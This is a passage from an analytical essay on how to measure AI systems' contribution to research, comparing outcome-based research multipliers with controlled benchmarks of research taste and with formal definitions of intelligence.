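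Their best reply is to imagine aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. NormalCorp would look as extreme to these aliens as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could give the same reasons to think it would gain little from its extra labour. If we think the aliens would be wrong about NormalCorp but still doubt that AutomatedCorp would gain much, we need specific evidence that the returns run out at human speed, because general doubts about bottlenecks would apply equally to both companies.

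The thought experiment makes it harder to believe that research multipliers would barely respond to better AI. But most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from the speed and number of its researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, applied well beyond its trusted range, a 50-fold gain in speed alone makes research 8.6 times as fast. Having 50 times as many researchers raises this to about 16, using the power of 0.3. To reach a multiplier of 20, the researchers need to be only about 1.4 times as productive as today's. The 50-fold speed also includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. So AutomatedCorp could have a very high research multiplier with AI that was hardly better than an ordinary member of staff, provided it was fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers.

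### Holding the other inputs fixed

The requirement that a measure stay constant when other inputs change may be too strict, because researchers can measure a multiplier while holding everything except the model fixed. METR's fixed-task pilot did this, so the 1.8-fold speed-up it found came mainly from the newer model.

This objection is correct, and it limits the conclusion to measures taken in uncontrolled conditions, which include nearly all the figures for whole companies and economies. Nobody can rerun 2026 at Anthropic with the old supply of chips, so METR and Tadepalli can disagree about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI.

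Controlled measures also have a weakness, because their results apply only to the conditions the researchers chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two setups of a test of whether a model can work out how unfamiliar game-like environments operate. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, in a setup that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The model was the same in both setups, so it would be odd to say that it became more intelligent, but it is also hard to say which score reflects its intelligence.

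### Speed and numbers as forms of intelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways in which a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. A "speed" superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A "collective" superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. A "quality" superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much smarter. On this view, a company that runs ten times as many copies of its model has a more intelligent system, even if no single copy has improved. A multiplier that rises with the number of copies would therefore track intelligence.

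Ordinary speech gives this some support, since people say that a group worked out something none of its members could have. But Bostrom's categories cover only minds, and much of what raises an outcome measure does no thinking. A chip running an experiment is more like a scientific instrument than a researcher. In the example of the company with ten times the chips, the 2.8-fold gain came entirely from experiments. More trial sites for rentosertib could also raise an outcome measure without being a form of superintelligence.

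Keeping the forms of intelligence separate also helps show how much of a company's advantage a thief could take by stealing its model. The thief would get whatever advantage came from the model's quality, but would need a comparable number of chips to run as many copies. A single figure for the company's collective intelligence wouldn't distinguish model quality from the number of copies.

### Better taste and fewer experiments

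The claim that a scarce input can hold back progress assumes that research needs a certain amount of that input, but a cleverer researcher may need less. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with enough research taste could learn everything needed for the next design from experiments that other people had already run. If each improvement in taste also made the next one come sooner, the result could be a "tastularity", a runaway growth in taste that keeps progress accelerating without any more chips.

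In Greenblatt's formula, a researcher who needs half as many experiments effectively has twice the experiment compute. The earlier example counted a better model only as extra labour. If the new model also needed half as many experiments, research would go twice as fast, not 1.5 times as fast.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this saving for 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. It used eight new research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results, but a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8 in every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of total time, whichever came first.

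Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed / chip time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

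If the 2.3 applied to all of a company's experiments, Greenblatt's formula suggests that research would go about 1.45 times as fast as with the best experts choosing the experiments (2.3^0.45). The confidence interval gives a range from 1.07 to 1.9. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim about scarce inputs. A better model can speed up research without more chips by getting more out of the ones the company already has.

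No model is close to making experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive guess, that the score would be the same as last time, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. Extrapolating the trend suggests that models will close 90% of the gap in 2030, but only for small experiments on familiar kinds of problem, where the model is given several earlier scores.

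Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would probably be lower for messier research. TasteVal's tasks have quick, reliable scores, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own way of measuring progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5's fell by the same proportion, it would be about 1.1. However, the comparison is unfair to the models because the human baseline still came from experts who had the scores. Four tasks are also too few for the fall to be statistically significant.

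People were still better at judging whether a result was more than chance. Those who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied from one run to the next, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck.

The models' best work also contained nothing fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 final submissions, and it found many adaptations and combinations of known methods but no component that was new to the literature. A check of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. The human experts also invented nothing on these tasks, so this doesn't show that people are more original. Forty hours on one chip may not give people or models much reason to try inventing something new.

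### What a controlled multiplier still leaves open

TasteVal controls far more than a company survey does, but its figures still depend on choices about thinking time and units. Jaffe and Sherburn limited the compute for experiments but not how much the models could think within the overall time limit. On six of the tasks, they tested Opus 5 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a setup that made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. Opus 5's multiplier rose with the number of tokens it wrote.

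With the extra thinking, Opus 5 was 1.38 times as efficient with experiments as at its highest ordinary setting, and the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this step alone might be due to chance. If the gain is real, a company can improve the same model's taste by spending more on thinking. This gives Bostrom's view some support, because the quality of thought is hard to separate from the amount within a single model.

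The comparison with people also depends on spending. Attempts cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's pay. The model might have done even better with an equal budget.

The choice of units affects the trend even more. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores of the same attempts, ignoring how quickly the models reached them. By that measure, performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

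These results are compatible because later improvements usually take more chip time than earlier ones. Suppose the score rises with the fifth root of chip time. A model that finishes 15% above the expert will have reached the expert's final score in half the chip time, so a small gain in score appears as a large gain in efficiency. Both units are valid, but a forecaster asking whether AI's research judgment is accelerating gets opposite answers from the same data. Lewis's objection that AI capability has no natural scale therefore applies even to a well-controlled experiment.

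### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, but choosing the problem is a large part of research taste. A company with excellent experimenters can still waste its chips on the wrong questions. The evidence that AI can choose problems well is much weaker than the evidence that it can work well on a problem it is given.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research and tested whether they could tell which one experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on tests of practical work. Few models clearly did better than guessing, since almost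 all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Opus 5 is the most useful case because it took both kinds of test. It used compute about as efficiently as the best human experts on four TasteVal tasks, but could barely predict which safety proposals researchers would prefer. Either designing experiments and choosing projects are quite separate skills, or at least one of the tests measures something other than these skills.

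TASTE has only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A more serious weakness is that the correct answers are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed their disagreements. Baig and colleagues raised it by having the researchers talk in pairs, then keeping only judgments they felt strongly about and pairs of proposals with a large difference in scores. The models had no such discussion. A model could therefore lose marks for being right when the researchers were wrong, although this seems unlikely to explain why so many scores were near chance.

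Research in other fields suggests the same division. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to propose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models were close to the researchers in broad direction but far behind in their specific approaches. This method favours predicting what researchers will do over having good ideas, since a brilliant proposal that no researcher pursued would count as a miss.

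The difference between designing experiments and choosing problems matters for forecasts of runaway progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's estimates for the other inputs. The share of simulations in which improving taste was enough to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as quickly as skill at designing experiments, and the results on TASTE give good reason to doubt that.

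They also applied the trend to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate had left out research taste. On TasteVal, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with about a 16% rise in what a model gets from its experiments. If AI ran all the research, the condition would hold for most of the plausible range of returns to researcher quality, which are uncertain. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would hold for at most the upper half of that range, and for none of it if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So whether the same gain in taste leads to runaway progress depends on how a company divides its budget.

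### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if researchers could completely remove the effects of chips, copies and staff from a research multiplier, the result would measure only the model's ability at AI research, which may be very different from its ability at other tasks.

In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, such a multiplier would measure narrow capabilities but not the broad ones that raise output across the economy. A system could make AI research ten times as fast and still be of little use to a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and developers may lack the data to train models for other kinds of work.

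They say their clean division between work that computers can check and work that is harder to check is a strong simplification. The checkable work includes much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the wider world, though very unevenly. Skills learned on checkable tasks might also eventually spread to the other kind. Tests of general capability have the same problem, since Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

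Conversely, a new model might be better than its predecessor at law, medicine and teaching but no better at improving AI. Its maker's research multiplier would stay the same, although most people would call the new model more intelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that "the returns to intelligence" and the differences between AI systems and human researchers are poorly understood, so they do not commit to a full formula for how capability, people and experiments combine. For their purposes, they need only measure how much research effort rises when capability rises and the other inputs stay the same. This is a sensible way to forecast acceleration, but it does not establish what the capability is.

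### What "intelligence" means

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program. Researchers use the sum as a definition and approximate it in real tests.

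By Legg and Hutter's definition, a model that is very good at AI research and poor at everything else isn't very intelligent, however high its research multiplier. An agent's speed doesn't affect its score, because the definition counts turns rather than seconds, and extra chips raise the score only if they lead the agent to choose better actions. No agent can score above 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. A research multiplier that rose from 10 to 1,000 therefore couldn't be proportional to intelligence as they define it.

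François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled at a task with enough training. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. A model that speeds up AI research after training on huge amounts of machine learning code has shown skill, but it may have learned that skill very inefficiently.

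TasteVal's compute multiplier is closer to this idea than a company's research multiplier, because it rewards learning more from fewer experiments. But it doesn't count the experience that went into training the model. ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, tries to reduce the advantage of prior experience by using unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize found that on 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. By Chollet's definition, this is better evidence of intelligence than a faster research programme, although the large difference between Astra's scores in the two setups is a reason for caution.

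Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think it is a mistake to focus on intelligence rather than power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people did before farming, but they have far more power because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, it is fine for an outcome measure to rise when a company gets more chips or a regulator speeds up approvals, because those changes give people and AI systems more power, whether or not any model has improved.

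This is a good defence of using outcome measures to describe what AI is doing now, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do next, because a shortage of one input can hide a large improvement for a while. If a company developed a much better model but lacked the chips to run it widely or test its ideas, its research multiplier might stay close to normal until the chips arrived, then rise very quickly. A controlled test of the model could reveal the improvement months earlier.
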